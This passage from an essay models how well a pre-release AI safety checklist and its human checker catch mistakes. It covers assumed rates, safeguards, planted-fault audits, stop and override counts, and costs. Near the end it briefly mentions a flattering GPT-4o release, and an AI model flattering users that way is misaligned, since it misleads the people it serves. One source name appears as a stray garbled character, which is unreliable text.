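|---|---|---|---|---|
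| Nurse: a resident hasn't washed his hands | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 84% |
| Release checker: the tests covered an older version | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Release checker: the company has underestimated the risk | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2% |

The nurse stands beside the resident, has a clear rule and knows the senior doctor will support her. The release checker may see only a summary of the tests, and stopping the release could delay a launch hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

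In the old-version case, about four in five mistakes reach the public, even though the checker notices the mismatch more often than not, objects half the time when she does, and most of her stops hold. Improving only one of these rates can't fix this. If she noticed every mismatch but nothing else changed, the company would correct only 0.50 × 0.70, or 35 per cent, of them.

Four safeguards could help, and they work on different factors. The effects below are again assumptions, applied to the old-version case.

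| Safeguard | Notices | Calls a stop | Stop holds | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Direct access to the evidence | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 32% |
| Protected employment | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Written overrides sent to the board | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 27% |
| A list that nobody can edit near a release | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 24% |
| All four | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 72% |

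Direct access means the checker can open the test records and query the live system herself, without relying on a summary by the team that wants to launch. Protected employment could mean only the board can dismiss her or cut her pay. Under the override rule, an executive who wants to override a stop has to sign a statement of the reasons, which goes to the board before the launch. Some executives would drop a weak case for going ahead rather than sign their names to it.

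A fixed list has a smaller effect, but it closes a loophole. If the list can change, the checker won't see a blank where an item has been deleted, and a decision-maker could lift a stop by declaring that the item no longer applies. In the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues found that practitioners mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, and one asked whether a team could skip stages that weren't relevant. Product managers know the product best, but a participant in the 2020 study said that the way companies reward them encourages them to look as if they have done the right thing.

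The company might therefore forbid changes to the list in the 30 days before a planned release, but it does need to revise the list between releases. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that reused one dataset's documentation form for another dataset that seemed similar. The form lacked sections that turned out to matter for the new data, and the team left them out again.

All four safeguards together raise the correction rate by 51 percentage points, more than the roughly 32 points their individual gains add up to, because each additional mistake the checker notices is also more likely to lead to a stop that holds. The factors can also affect each other. A checker who expects an executive to overrule her may not call a stop at all. If the override rule gave her enough confidence to call a stop 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, that rule alone would raise the correction rate to 32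 per cent rather than 27.

These safeguards help much less with a misjudged risk. Suppose all four raise the chances to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The company then corrects five times as many of these errors as before, but still only 12 per cent. The checker can read all the evidence and still be unsure that she is right, and a confident executive can sign a plausible statement of reasons.

For some items, software could stop the release. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, as 卜 describes them, require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A release system could similarly block a version whose identifier doesn't match the test records. That would raise the chance of a stop to nearly 1 and, with the other safeguards in place, the correction rate to about 90 per cent. Someone would still have to check that nobody had switched the system off.

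### Signs of a paper checklist

A company can learn very little about any of these chances from a completed form, and neither study by Madaio and colleagues measured how a checklist performed in use. The company could learn a good deal from four kinds of record.

The simplest measure is the number of stops per release. A long run without a stop is suspicious, but only after many releases. If a company makes 12 releases a year and its checkers stop one in ten on average, it has a 28 per cent chance of going a year without a stop. The chance of going 40 releases without one is about 1.5 per cent. Hospitals learn faster because they have more cases. The Hopkins unit had 38 insertions in the first month.

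The override rate is the share of stops that a senior person overrules. A high rate suggests either that checkers object too readily or that executives don't listen, and someone has to read the cases to find out which. A rate of zero may mean that checkers call only the stops they expect executives to accept. The company should also count stops that the checker withdrew after a conversation with her manager. A count of NASA's overrides would have left out the objection to Challenger's launch, because Thiokol's own managers withdrew it.

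*Planted omissions* are a more direct test. A few times a year, an internal auditor puts a deliberate fault into a release file, such as an old version identifier or a missing test result, to see whether the checker stops the release. The auditor keeps a sealed record of each fault and corrects the file before launch if nobody has objected. She should never switch off a real filter that protects the public. If the executives don't know about the fault either, the exercise also tests whether they respect the checker's decision to stop the release.

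Planted omissions provide evidence even when real mistakes are rare, but a few won't measure the catch rate precisely. If checkers catch 14 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. That is still enough to distinguish a checker who catches most faults from one who signs everything. The method works less well for items 7 and 8. An auditor could give reviewers an old safety case with a known error, but spotting an error that someone has already found is easier than judging a new kind of model.

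The last record is the time before sign-off. If a reviewer approves a 150-page report four minutes after receiving it, she hasn't read it. A signature dated before the final test finished is even clearer evidence. Long times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it. Reviewers who know that the company measures their time may also wait before signing, so an auditor should look at these records without setting a target for review time.

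### What the checklist costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. Giving the board five working days adds a week to a release unless other preparations can continue in the meantime. That may be too long for a minor update, and a company will want an exemption. But the exemption needs a clear definition, because people in a hurry will describe large changes as small ones. It also can't cover every update to an existing model, because that would have exempted the flattering version of GPT-4o.

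False stops are another drawback, and they may outnumber justified ones. If a checker wrongly fails each of the six factual items 2 per cent of the time, about 11 in every 100 releases will have at least one false stop. If 10 in every 100 really have a missed item, and she notices and stops 76 per cent of those, as she would with all four safeguards, she will make about 8 justified stops, and an executive reviewing the year could fairly say that most of her stops were mistakes.

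This matters less than it seems if mistaken stops are easy to correct. An engineer can clear up a misread version number in an hour, much as a team leader on a Toyota line can cancel a pull of the cord. A mistaken stop over whether the risk is acceptable could take weeks to resolve and badly damage the checker's credibility. This is another reason to let her block the release over items 1 to 6 but only demand written reasons on items 7 and 8.

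The most serious drawback is that a checklist may draw attention to what is easy to check. One participant in the 2020 study was suspicious of checklists because, in their experience, highly procedural processes lead people to think about fairness procedurally. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites warnings from several studies about "check-the-box" exercises. Deng and colleagues describe a worse problem than inattention, in which extensive checking made a conclusion less reliable. In one study they reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to try to justify the model.

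For a rough estimate, suppose that a quarter of the expected harm from AI releases comes from missed factual items and three-quarters from misjudged risks, and that correcting an error removes its share of the harm. With all four safeguards, the checklist would prevent 27 per cent of the harm (0.25 × 72 per cent plus 0.75 × 12 per cent). Without them, it would prevent about 7 per cent. With the safeguards, the first six items account for two-thirds of the benefit, although they address only a quarter of the expected harm.

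If six ticks reassure executives into spending less time on items 7 and 8, the company could lose some of that benefit or even end up worse off than with no list. The form could discourage this by putting the two judgement items at the top, each with space for reasons instead of a tick box.
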